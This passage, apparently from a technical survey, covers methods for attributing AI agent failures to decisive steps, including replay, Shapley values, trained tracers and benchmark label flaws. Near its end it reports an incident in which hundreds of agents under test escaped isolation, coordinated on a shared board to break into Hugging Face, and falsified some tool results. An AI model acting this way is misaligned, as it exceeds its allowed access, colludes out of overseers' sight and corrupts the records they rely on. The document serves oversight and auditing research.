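Lu and colleagues also checked an attribution by intervening. A generator trained on skin images from ten hospitals had learned a false association between sex and melanoma, with a correlation of 0.21. When they retrained it without the hospital with the highest attribution, the correlation fell to almost zero.

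For agents, the second term could be large, because a smaller model is a different agent. *AttriBoT* (2024), which attributes answers to parts of a prompt, found that smaller stand-in models gave attributions less faithful to the original model.

Residual correction can address this too, if the auditor fits the trees to a simulation and keeps the real replays for the correction. If the trees' predictions were off by 1 for 5% of coalitions, spread evenly, 1,000 real replays would give each action's Shapley value a standard error of about 0.03. That is accurate enough to confirm the three causes of the storage leak, each with a share of ⅓, but not to find 40 joint causes, each with a share of 0.025.

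## Naming the cause from the log without replay

The approach that takes the least computation uses no replays. The auditor gives the log to a language model, or to a classifier trained for the purpose, and gets back the number of the step it identifies as the cause. For the storage run, this can take a single model call, whereas one replay from the start generates 2,000 actions. But the answer only predicts what an intervention would show, so its value depends on how often such predictions are right.

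### Three ways to read a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, made this prediction a task that researchers can score. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They used the same definition of a decisive step that Liao and colleagues later adopted, but applied it by reading the log, without replaying anything. They were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

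An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from a hand-designed team and have up to 130 steps. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o read them in three ways:

- All at once: the model gets the whole log and names the step.
- Step by step: the model gets one step after another and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then gets only that half, until one step is left.

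The next table shows how often each strategy found the exact step when the model did not know the correct answer to the task.

| Strategy | Short runs | Long runs | Tokens per long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 13.5% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 16.6% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

Reading step by step found the decisive step most often, with an average accuracy of 14.2% over both types of run, with and without the correct answer. Reading everything at once was best at finding the responsible agent (53.5%) but worst at finding the step. In runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three strategies found almost none of the decisive steps.

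These figures are out of date, because GPT-4o dates from 2024. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with direct prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4% of short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of long ones. The percentages imply 63 short and 28 long runs, so the second figure is 11 correct answers out of 28.

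The long runs in Who&When average about 52 steps, with roughly 330 tokens per step. At that rate, reading the log of the storage run in one call would take about 660,000 tokens. Reading it step by step, with the log so far repeated in every call, could take up to 660 million.

### Runs of 150 steps

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on long runs. It contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from software engineering, command-line work, travel planning, everyday services and web browsing. Annotators marked the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. In half of the runs, at least 48 steps follow that step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the logs for every method in the next table.

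| Method | Exact step | Within five steps | Responsible role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 3.4% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| Step by step | 5.3% | 16.9% | 22.2% |
| All at once | 7.6% | 19.9% | 26.2% |
| ECHO | 13.2% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 37.4% | 51.1% |

ECHO chooses its answer by a vote among several model-written analyses. RCTA, proposed by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, first summarises the log in segments and uses the summaries to select suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps and any earlier message in which one agent instructed another. Finally, the model decides whether the error was already in the instruction or arose when the agent carried it out. In the storage run, this comparison could trace the error from the copy at action 1,940 back to the transfer plan at action 1,212, but it would reach action 310 only if RCTA had selected that action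 from the summaries.

Binary search does poorly because it cannot recover from a wrong choice. Finding one step among 156 takes about seven halvings, so an accuracy of 3.4% means that the model chose the correct half only about 63% of the time, if all halvings are equally difficult. At that rate, a search over 2,000 actions would need 11 correct choices in a row and would find the step 0.6% of the time. TracLLM's group search is less fragile because it keeps several groups at each level.

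Human annotators found the task difficult too. Zhang, Feng and colleagues have labels from more than one person for 294 of the runs. Two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of comparisons, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. A method that did as well as one annotator would therefore score about 40% against another. The final labels should be more reliable, since two experts reviewed the disagreements and the team discarded 60 unclear runs, but nobody knows how much higher a perfect reader could score. The ranking of the methods seems more reliable than the scores. The team drew one human label at random for each of the 294 runs, repeated this 10,000 times, and RCTA came first every time.

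Changing the model affects the results less than changing the method. On a subset of 200 runs, 40 from each source, GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0% of the steps when reading the whole log at once, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 7.5%. With RCTA, they found 30.0% and 27.0%. Kimi K3 with RCTA scored highest, at 31.5%.

It is unclear how these results extend to thousands of actions. The longest group contains about a fifth of the runs, most of them with 221 to 400 steps. RCTA's accuracy on that group was 23.6%, higher than on the next-longest group. All the methods did best on the shortest runs, but accuracy did not fall steadily with length among the longer runs. The groups also contain different kinds of task, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length.

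*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why the cause of a failure is hard to find in a long log. Annotators counted 381 mistakes in 50 failed runs, or about eight per run, but only one in each run was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. A reader who blames the first mistake will therefore usually have stopped too early, while working back from the visible failure may lead them to blame a consequence of the decisive mistake.

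TRAJDEBUG follows each mistake through the log. It records a mistake only if it can quote both the mistaken text and the evidence that contradicts it. It then checks whether the agent corrected the mistake and whether the mistake left a trace at the end, and a model chooses among the mistakes that left one. On 86 coding runs averaging 120 steps, TRAJDEBUG found 24.4% of the decisive steps, while seven models given a plain prompt found 7–17%. TRAJDEBUG beat the best of those models by six runs, 21 to 15. On 400 customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, there was practically no difference (52.8% against 52.5%).

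Requiring each diagnosis to quote a contradiction from the log reduces invented diagnoses, but it could exclude action 310 of the storage run. That action opened a folder to get a test working, which may not have contradicted anything in the log up to that point. It became harmful because the agent never closed the folder, and that omission does not appear as a step in the log.

### Trained tracers, error graphs and activations

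Some researchers train a model specifically to name the cause from the log. The best known is AgenTracer, which has 8 billion parameters. According to Canale and Soulis, its training labels come from replaying failed runs with corrections and from deliberately inserting faults into runs. The replays happen once, before training, so an auditor can use the finished model without replaying anything. When AgenTracer was not given the correct answer to the agents' task, it found 37.3% of the decisive steps in the short runs of Who&When and 20.7% in the long ones.

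Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, instead prompts GPT-4o to reconstruct how the error spread. It traces backwards from the visible failure through the steps that supplied information to it, then forwards again, noting where a deviation arose, spread or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which the agents repeat the same failed attempt, because these may have no clear chain of information. This leaves at most four candidate steps. The model then judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. Liao and colleagues call this counterfactual verification, although the method doesn't execute the repairs.

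EMFA found 50.0% of the decisive steps in short runs and 32.8% in long ones, the best results in its own October 2026 comparison, which included AgenTracer. The results depend heavily on the model that reads the log. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, EMFA found 40.5% in short runs and 24.6% in long ones. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, direct prompting of GPT-5.6 Terra did about as well as EMFA with GPT-4o, although on only half of the runs.

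A good score on Who&When also may not carry over to longer runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five older methods on both datasets with the same DeepSeek model. The methods' accuracy fell from 30–36% on Who&When to 3–13% on LongRCA Bench. One of them, FALAT, traces dependencies between steps much as EMFA does, and it found only 2.8% of the responsible steps in the longer runs. The tasks also differ between the datasets, so length is not the only possible reason for the drop.

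Zheng and colleagues have a model read the log and take its internal activations at the last token of each step. They fit a linear probe, a simple classifier, to score how likely each step is to be the decisive one, and pick the step with the highest score. Across seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, the probes found 37–48% of the decisive steps in short runs, compared with 11–24% for the best of three prompts on the same models. In long runs, the probes found 18–29% and prompting found 4–18%.

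The comparison between probes and prompted models does not establish Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the models "know" the decisive step but do not say it, because the probes learn from labelled runs in the same dataset and the prompted models do not. A probe could partly learn where annotators tend to place the label, and they report no comparison with a rule based on position alone. Their other method, grafting, is somewhat better evidence. It strengthens the influence of attention heads that tend to focus on the decisive step, so the model itself names that step more often. Grafting found the decisive step in 22–38% of short runs, but it also uses labels to choose the heads.

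The activations of the agent that produced the run are another possible signal. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) measures how far each step's activations lie from those in successful runs, which requires no labelled failures. This method detects failed runs fairly well. It ranked a random failed run above a random successful one 79% of the time, compared with 64% when runs were ranked by transcript length. It was much worse at finding the step at fault, with accuracies of 12%, 31% and 53% on three sets of runs. Both kinds of activation method require access to a model's internals. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) avoids this requirement by using an open model's log-probabilities to rank another agent's individual tool calls by correctness, but a correct call can still cause harm later.

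### How much of the score comes from the labels

A rule that ignores the log's contents and always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on those same three sets of runs. It beat every method that Naagarajan and Streif tried, including a GPT-4o judge.

The agents handle airline and retail customers, and most of their failures are omissions, in which the agent stops or passes the customer to a human with the job unfinished. No action made the goal unreachable, so the labelling convention is to mark the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. When Naagarajan and Streif explained this convention to another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. This suggests that much of its error came from not knowing which step to look for, rather than from being unable to read the log.

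To find failures with a less arbitrary label, they cut each failed run after every step and applied the correct actions to the database from there. If the correct final state was still possible after one step but not after the next, that next step was decisive. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step. On a set of 38 verified failures, the best rule based on position was right 44% of the time and a random guess 43%. (Random guesses do so well because the runs are very short.)

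This replay test detects only a point of no return, which is narrower than the definition in Who&When. In the storage run, the agent could still have made the folder private after action 310. The records were not exposed until the copy at action 1,940, so the test would identify the copy as the cause. Correcting each action in turn would instead identify action 310 as the earliest decisive step. Similarly, an agent that gave up too early might have succeeded if it had continued, even though its last step did nothing irreversible. The figure of 66 in 596 therefore measures how often an irreversible action was responsible, not how often a correction would have helped.

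The share of failures with a point of no return also varied from 0% to 87% across agents and benchmarks. On one coding benchmark, the share was 8% when the repaired program had to pass its tests and 52% when a failure counted as recoverable whenever the reference patch could still be applied. An auditor who reads that a method finds the "decisive step" needs to know which definition the labels use.

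Many failed runs also contain more than one error. In TRAIL, a collection of 143 real agent logs, human annotators marked several errors in 81% of the logs, with an average of four errors per log. If the answer key lists only one step, a reader who names a different real error is counted as wrong.

Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the content, which always names the first, middle or last step. On Who&When, always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the short runs, and always naming the last is right in 12.1% of the long ones. They applied this correction to published results for AgenTracer and three other systems:

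- RAFFLES relies on a language model's reasoning about possible faults.
- CORRECT transfers knowledge about errors from earlier failures.
- CHIEF turns the log into a hierarchical causal graph and works backwards through it.

| Method | Runs | Accuracy | Lead over position, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | short | 51.6% | 36 (25 to 46) |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer | short | 42.9% | 27 (16 to 37) |
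| CORRECT | short | 38.1% | 22 (12 to 33) |
| AgenTracer | short | 37.3% | 21 (11 to 32) |
| Best original Who&When result | short | 25.4% | 10 (−1 to 19) |
| CHIEF | long | 29.3% | 17 (2 to 31) |
| RAFFLES | long | 27.6% | 16 (2 to 29) |
| AgenTracer | long | 20.7% | 9 (−5 to 21) |
| CORRECT | long | 17.2% | 5 (−7 to 17) |
| Best original Who&When result | long | 8.6% | −3 (−14 to 7) |

All the specialised systems keep a clear advantage on the short runs, but only CHIEF and RAFFLES keep one on the long runs, where it could be as small as two points. The comparison is somewhat generous, because always naming the second step would be right in 26% of the short runs, which is more than the best original result but well below the specialised systems. EMFA was not in this comparison, but subtracting the same baselines gives it leads of about 34 points on short runs and 21 on long ones, so it would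 probably keep its advantage too.

LongRCA Bench is less open to this objection, because always naming the last step would be wrong in most of its runs. Its role labels are more predictable. Always naming the role most often responsible in each of the five sources would be right 40.3% of the time overall (the annotators' agreement rate is the same by coincidence). RCTA's 51.1% for roles is therefore less impressive than its 24.1% for steps.

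Labels can also be predictable from the format of the log. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, a later dataset made by inserting an error into a run and then letting the agent continue. In runs from one agent, which plays a text game, the written reasoning stops after the inserted error, so the last step with any reasoning is the labelled one in 310 of 311 runs.

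Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these labels. The models found 99.7–100% of the errors in runs kept out of training, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. When Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning after the error with text about the task, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points for the fine-tuned models and by at most nine for models without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models had learned to detect where the reasoning ended rather than the mistake itself.

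The wording of a step can reveal an error just as clearly. In another agent's runs from the same dataset, the reasoning continues past the error, but a simple word-counting classifier still found 95% of the errors. It looked at each step in isolation, so it could not have compared a claim with earlier evidence, as an auditor wants a reader to do.

Inserted errors seem to be the main problem. On AFTraj, a dataset that mixes inserted and natural failures, a word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% overall. The classifier was right on 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The equal overall scores are misleading because an audit deals with natural failures.

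This is a reason to be cautious about tracers trained on inserted faults. AgenTracer was partly trained on them, but that does not explain its lead on short runs, because the failures in Who&When are natural. An auditor considering a trained tracer can repeat Xu and Gao's test by changing the formatting or adding harmless text after the labelled step, then checking whether the tracer's answer stays the same.

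### Scoring a diagnosis by its repair

ReplayRCA, by Canale and Soulis, uses no labels. A model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The model is scored on the effect of that replacement relative to the paired placebo. Only the scoring uses replays, and an auditor could check any single diagnosis with the same replay procedure.

The test covered 13 models and 62 failures averaging 66 steps. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, raising the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points (interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The ranking also depends on reasoning effort. The four Claude models ran below their maximum effort, and at maximum Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points, enough to move it from last place to fourth.

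A model's overall score is more stable than its diagnosis of a particular run. When GPT-6 Luna read the same 62 logs a second time, its score changed by only 3.5 points, but it chose a different step in about a quarter of the runs. An auditor explaining a single failure could have the model read the log several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning.

Canale and Soulis also compared repair with agreement, labelling each failure with the step that the other models chose most often. Ranking the models by agreement with this label had a correlation of only 0.43 with ranking them by repair. GPT-6 Astra came first for agreement and eighth for repair. They conclude that the two measure different things, but the repair ranking is so noisy that a low correlation is unsurprising. Its split-half reliability, which measures how well rankings from two halves of the failures agree,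 is 0.47. The consensus step was still a useful guide, since diagnoses that chose it raised the success rate by 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 for diagnoses that chose other steps.

When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to always intervene at the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. It did not fall further because a late correction can still repair many runs, for example when the only thing missing is an email.

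A second experiment tested whether models could prevent failures as well as explain them afterwards. Models watched the same failing runs as they unfolded and could replace one action just before it took irreversible effect. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 points on this test, down from 45.2 when explaining failures afterwards. It often used its one replacement early to make the agent look something up, and the agent could then repeat its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference.

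A successful repair does not show that the reader found the original cause, or even an action that contributed to the failure. Suppose a model proposes replacing action 1,939 of the storage run, a harmless file listing, with a command that makes the folder private. The copy then goes to a private folder and nothing leaks, so the diagnosis gets full credit. But action 1,939 did not contribute to the leak. The agent had made the folder public more than 1,600 actions earlier. Replacing any action between 310 and 1,940 with the same command would also prevent the leak, as long as the agent does not make the folder public again.

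ReplayRCA shows that a model can repair a failure without fully understanding it. In 33 of the failures, part of the information was in images. Two of the models could not process images, yet they raised the success rate on these failures by 42.4 and 39.4 percentage points, about the same as the average for all models. Often the agent had never opened the image, so a model could repair the failure by making the agent open it, without knowing what the image contained.

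A correct diagnosis may also not be enough to repair a failure. The password leak, for instance, would need two corrections. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model, and Canale and Soulis note that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

These results are limited evidence about rare accidents, because Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and seldom recovered in replays. If the storage agent leaks the records in 1% of fresh runs, as assumed earlier, its leak would almost certainly not have qualified. Such a failure depends on an unusual choice somewhere in the log, and no one has yet tested on a large scale how often a reader can find that choice.

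## What a safety audit requires of an attribution

Researchers have mostly judged attribution methods by measures borrowed from feature explanation, such as average error, correlation with exact values and the share of variation predicted. Those measures suit a developer who wants to know what a model generally relies on. An auditor, however, has to explain one harmful run, and an operator will use the explanation to decide which permission to remove or which agent to switch off. A missed cause can produce the same harm again, whereas the auditor can rule out a wrongly flagged action with only a few more replays.

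### How a small average error hides a missed cause

In the noise-free storage run, actions 310, 1,212 and 1,940 each have an exact Shapley value of 1/3, and the other 1,997 actions have a value of zero. One possible estimate, A, gives action 310 a value of zero and divides its share between the other two causes. Another, B, is off by 0.01 for every action, too high for half of them and too low for the rest.

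| | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions 310, 1,212 and 1,940 | 0, ½, ½ | 0.32 to 0.34 each |
| All other actions | 0 | −0.01 or 0.01 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Cosine similarity to the exact values | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Largest error | 0.33 | 0.01 |

An auditor can see all three causes at a glance in estimate B, but estimate A scores better on all three usual measures, even though relying on it would leave the folder public. Even an attribution that gave every action zero would have a mean absolute error of only 0.0005. In a long run, thousands of correct zeros outweigh one serious mistake. The Leverage SHAP guarantee has the same weakness because it limits only the total squared error.

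A limit on the largest error is more useful to an auditor, as is recall, the share of real causes that the method finds. Recall also has to be high in each audit, not just on average. If a method finds each real cause 95% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three causes of the storage leak in 86% of audits. If the leak had 40 causes, it would find all of them in only 13%.

### Harms that rarely occur

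A replay shows only whether the harm occurred, so a rare harm is easy to miss. If a coalition leaks in 1% of continuations, a sample of 20 will contain no leak 82% of the time, and an auditor could conclude that the coalition is safe.

How much does an absence of harm prove? If each continuation causes harm with probability $p$, then $N$ independent continuations all avoid it with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

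$$p = 1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: zero events in $N$ trials leave a 95% upper bound near $3/N$ on the true rate. With 16 harmless continuations, the rate of harm could still be as high as 17%. Getting the bound down to 1% takes 300 continuations, and 0.1% takes 3,000.

Showing that an action mattered can take far fewer continuations than measuring how often the agent still leaks after a correction. Suppose the auditor replays the storage run from the transfer plan at action 1,212, and nearly all of 16 continuations leak with the original plan while none of 16 leak with a corrected one. This is enough to show that the plan mattered. But an operator who wants to put the corrected agent back to work also needs to know how often it would still leak, and 16 continuations are too few to estimate that rate well. Small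 differences between leak rates take the most continuations to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a leak rate of 2% from one of 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 2,300 continuations for each version being compared.

Permutation sampling needs only one continuation per coalition, but an audit usually makes a claim about one particular coalition, such as "with the folder private, the records would not have leaked". Testing that claim to within 1% takes 300 continuations from the start of the storage run, or about 600,000 actions. If each continuation lasts three days, running them all on 100 machines takes nine days.

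The bound applies only to the conditions of the replay. If 300 continuations all use the same unrealistic mock service, they share its faults and are not independent evidence about the real one. An agent that suspects a test may also behave differently in a replay than in the original run, and more continuations will not reveal this. The paired placebo, in which the auditor keeps the original actions, gives a partial check. If the harm stops recurring there, the replay may not be reproducing the conditions that led to it.

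### When 700 agents share the harm

Suppose 700 agents contribute equally to an attack. Each then has a Shapley value of 1/700, or about 0.0014. No agent stands out, and the share is the same whether the attack needed all of them or just one:

| The attack succeeds if | Shapley value | Leave-one-out effect | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 700 agents take part | 1/700 | 1 | 1 |
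| at least 350 take part | 1/700 | 0 | 1/351 |
| at least one takes part | 1/700 | 0 | 1/700 |

An operator can prevent the attack in the top row by stopping any one agent, but must stop all 700 to prevent the attack in the bottom row.

Such small shares are also hard to estimate. In all three cases, each random order gives all the credit to the one agent whose addition makes the attack succeed. On average, it takes about 5,000 orders, or 3.5 million evaluations, for every agent to receive credit at least once. Leave-one-out effects take 701 evaluations and fully determine the result in the top row.

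Diluted shares are sometimes accurate. If each of 700 agents steals one of 700 records, a share of 1/700 correctly describes each agent's contribution. When the agents act together, though, the useful finding may be something they have in common, such as a channel for exchanging instructions. An auditor can find the channel only by treating it as a player, so the list of players should include permissions and shared services as well as actions.

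### Actual causation and degree of responsibility

Auditors usually start by asking whether this action was a cause of this outcome in this run, which is the question that theories of *actual causation* address. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, an action is a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some other arrangement of the circumstances, called a *contingency*, subject to conditions that exclude spurious dependence. In their account, an action's degree of responsibility falls as the number of changes the contingency requires rises.

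The degree therefore measures how close the outcome came to depending on the action. It lies between 0 and 1, but *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns against reading it as a probability. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the degree agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people assign responsibility.

Degree of responsibility has an advantage over Shapley values when an agent spreads a harmful plan over many steps. In the earlier example, customer records leak if one email goes out or if all ten steps of a scheduled job are in place. The email has a Shapley value of 10/11, and the ten steps share the remaining 1/11. If the job had needed only one step, the email and the job would have had ½ each, so splitting the job into ten necessary steps cuts its total share from ½ to 1/11. Each step still has a degree of responsibility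 of ½, because the leak would depend on that step if the email were removed. An auditor who prefers Shapley values can restore the job's share to ½ by treating the ten steps as a single unit.

Repeating an action lowers the degree of responsibility of each instance. If an agent leaks the same password in ten places, each leak has a degree of only 1/10. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies responsibility among agents that act in turn with incomplete information. Its measures are designed so that an agent cannot lower its own degree of responsibility by increasing the number of its actions that would have to change to prevent the outcome.

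They also show that a definition of cause has to consider why an agent acted. In an example they take from Halpern, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin sees this and adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. Halpern's modified definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, because the poison would have killed the victim without it. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison.

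The same problem arises if a software agent backs up some files and then deletes the originals because the backup exists. In a coalition that omits the backup but keeps the deletion, the files are lost. The backup therefore appears to have prevented a loss, even though the agent would not have deleted the originals without it.

To exclude such cases, Triantafyllou and colleagues count an action as part of a cause only if its agent would have had the same information at that point in the changed run. They compared definitions on a version of the card game Goofspiel with 12 actions per game. Under Halpern's definition, most games had at least 13 actual causes (a cause can be a set of actions), and in most games at least two actions violated the information condition. Correcting for this and for a related condition changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending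 on the measure. The choice of definition can therefore affect the results far more than a good sampler's estimation error.

Finding actual causes is also computationally intractable in general. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, approximate degrees of responsibility with a tree search that stops after a fixed amount of computation. On three card games, it almost always did better than random or brute-force search. But they found that even unlimited computation may not give a good approximation if the record of a game does not reveal the random events behind it. The method needs to estimate what would have happened in the same game with the same random events, and many different sets of random events may fit the record.

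The Shapley value avoids that difficulty by averaging over chance. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that researchers often use it to define degrees of blame. Its shares add up to the harm, so it suits decisions about dividing a cost. In the email example, the email and each step of the job have the same degree of responsibility, ½, although the email leaks the records by itself and the job fails if any one of its steps is missing. The Shapley values reflect that difference, with 10/11 for the email and 1/110 for each step. Random sampling estimates these values without bias and without a search for the smallest contingency. Because the values are additive, an auditor can average them over many incidents to see which tool or agent contributes most overall.

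### Ordinary and unsafe actions favour different methods

The method that best explains an agent's ordinary behaviour may be the wrong choice for explaining harm. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 1,351 annotated runs from three collections of agent tests. The runs contain 409 ordinary actions that served the user's task, 532 unsafe actions and 410 refusals. The annotations name one earlier component of the run as the primary cause of each, such as a user's instruction, a stored memory or a tool call with its result. The benchmark therefore covers the causes of individual actions but not the effects of those actions on the outcome.

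Chen, Sun and colleagues tested two simple methods on 1,349 of the runs. One reveals the components in order, as Qian and colleagues do, and the other measures each component's leave-one-out effect on the log-probability of the action. The next table shows how often each method ranked the annotated cause first. The last column shows how often always naming the component just before the action would be correct, calculated from the number of runs in which that component is the annotated cause.

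| Behaviour | Revealing in order | Leave-one-out | Always the previous component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action | 0.621 | 0.372 | 0.286 |
| Unsafe action | 0.341 | 0.541 | 0.356 |
| Refusal | 0.154 | 0.697 | 0.501 |

A team that tested methods on ordinary actions would choose revealing in order, but would then find only about a third of the causes of unsafe actions. On unsafe actions and refusals, that method does worse than always naming the previous component, although it did slightly better (0.368 against 0.325) on the 114 unsafe actions in one of the three collections.

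Both methods do worse when other components separate the cause from the action:

| Behaviour | In order, adjacent cause | In order, more distant | Leave-one-out, adjacent cause | Leave-one-out, more distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action | 1.000 | 0.469 | 1.000 | 0.120 |
| Unsafe action | 0.413 | 0.301 | 0.852 | 0.368 |
| Refusal | 0.180 | 0.127 | 0.946 | 0.446 |

The perfect scores come from runs in which the user's instruction was almost the only thing before the action. On unsafe actions, leave-one-out leads by 44 percentage points when the cause comes immediately before the action, but by only 7 when it comes earlier. Part of its advantage may come from a tendency to favour whatever came last.

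Some unsafe runs also have annotated chains. An *attack chain* contains the components through which an attacker's influence spread, and an *execution chain* contains the steps that carried out the unsafe behaviour. Averaged over the three collections, the top three components from leave-one-out contained 77% of the execution chain, compared with 42% for revealing in order. Revealing in order did better on attack chains, with 37% against 23%. An auditor looking for the origin of an attack would have missed most of the chain with either method, even though the average chain has fewer than two components.

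These results are weak evidence about long runs. The longest run has 97 components, and the greatest distance between a cause and an action is 23, whereas 1,630 actions separate opening the folder from the copy in the storage run. The labels are also uncertain. Chen, Sun and colleagues mention human review in their introduction, but the validation they describe consists of automatic format checks, a language-model reviewer, and another model pass to repair rejected labels. They acknowledge that some runs may have other plausible explanations. No one replayed the runs to check whether the annotated cause affected the action.

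### Investigating an attack by hundreds of agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs their behaviour from the records. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

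The investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, most very long and often many millions of tokens, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could read only a small part of this themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents for no benefit, the model went through every transcript, listed relevant entries and rated them from 1 to 5. The investigators then read selected passages and tried to check the model's conclusions.

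They also tested whether the records were complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and having an agent search for the action that produced each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages and the probable author of six more, but found neither for the remaining one. One failure in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of just under 5% on the failure rate, which is consistent with METR's estimate that its transcripts cover the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

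This check mattered because, on the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that they contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. An attribution based on those transcripts would have left out most of the possible causes, even if its estimates were accurate.

The model scored the influence of each important message from 1 to 5, based on how much it changed what the reading agent did. It also labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in how the test was scored and 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to inspect these labels in detail.

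Such evidence supports claims about the order of events and the reasons agents gave. METR could show who proposed a project, who read the proposal and what the reader then wrote about it. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. About 20% of the agents on the board took part in the attack before one agent confirmed a way in, and over 90% did afterwards. It is reasonable to infer that the discovery led the others to join.

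Whether the attack would have happened without a particular agent is a different question. If one agent had not set up the main message board, the others might have gathered on a separate board that other agents had started about five hours earlier, just as Billy's rock would have hit the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. A replay could have tested this, but the investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal research prototype not intended for release, and OpenAI deactivated it after the incident. METR judges that the agents together achieved things that even a single long-lived agent probably could not have, but says this is hard to know without further experiments.

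The records and the analysis both had faults. At least 96 transcripts contained tool results the agents had falsified, although every case METR found was a small test. The analysing agents made errors the team did not notice for some time, such as omitting a large amount of data from a draft figure. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, as about 5% of the agents, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account.

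The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate which motives drove the behaviour in serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Attribution over the actions of one run cannot show how training produced the behaviour, because the agent's training is the same in every coalition.

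### How much proof of causation the law requires

In civil cases, common-law courts usually ask whether, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's act. Replay rates can only sometimes settle this for a single run. Suppose the true rate of harm across continuations is 60% when the auditor keeps an action and 50% when the auditor replaces it. Of every 60 harmful runs with the action, between 10 and 50 would have been harmless if the action had been replaced and the random draws had stayed the same. The chance that the action was necessary in a given harmful run is therefore between 17% and 83%. More continuations would not narrow this range, because they only measure the two rates more precisely.

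Harm is easier to attribute to an action when it is rare without that action. If harm occurs in 20% of runs with the action and 1% without it, at least 19 of every 20 harmful runs that included the action would have been harmless without it. In general, this minimum share exceeds one half when the action more than doubles the rate of harm. An auditor still needs enough continuations to establish both rates, and the result applies only to the replacement the auditor chose for the action.

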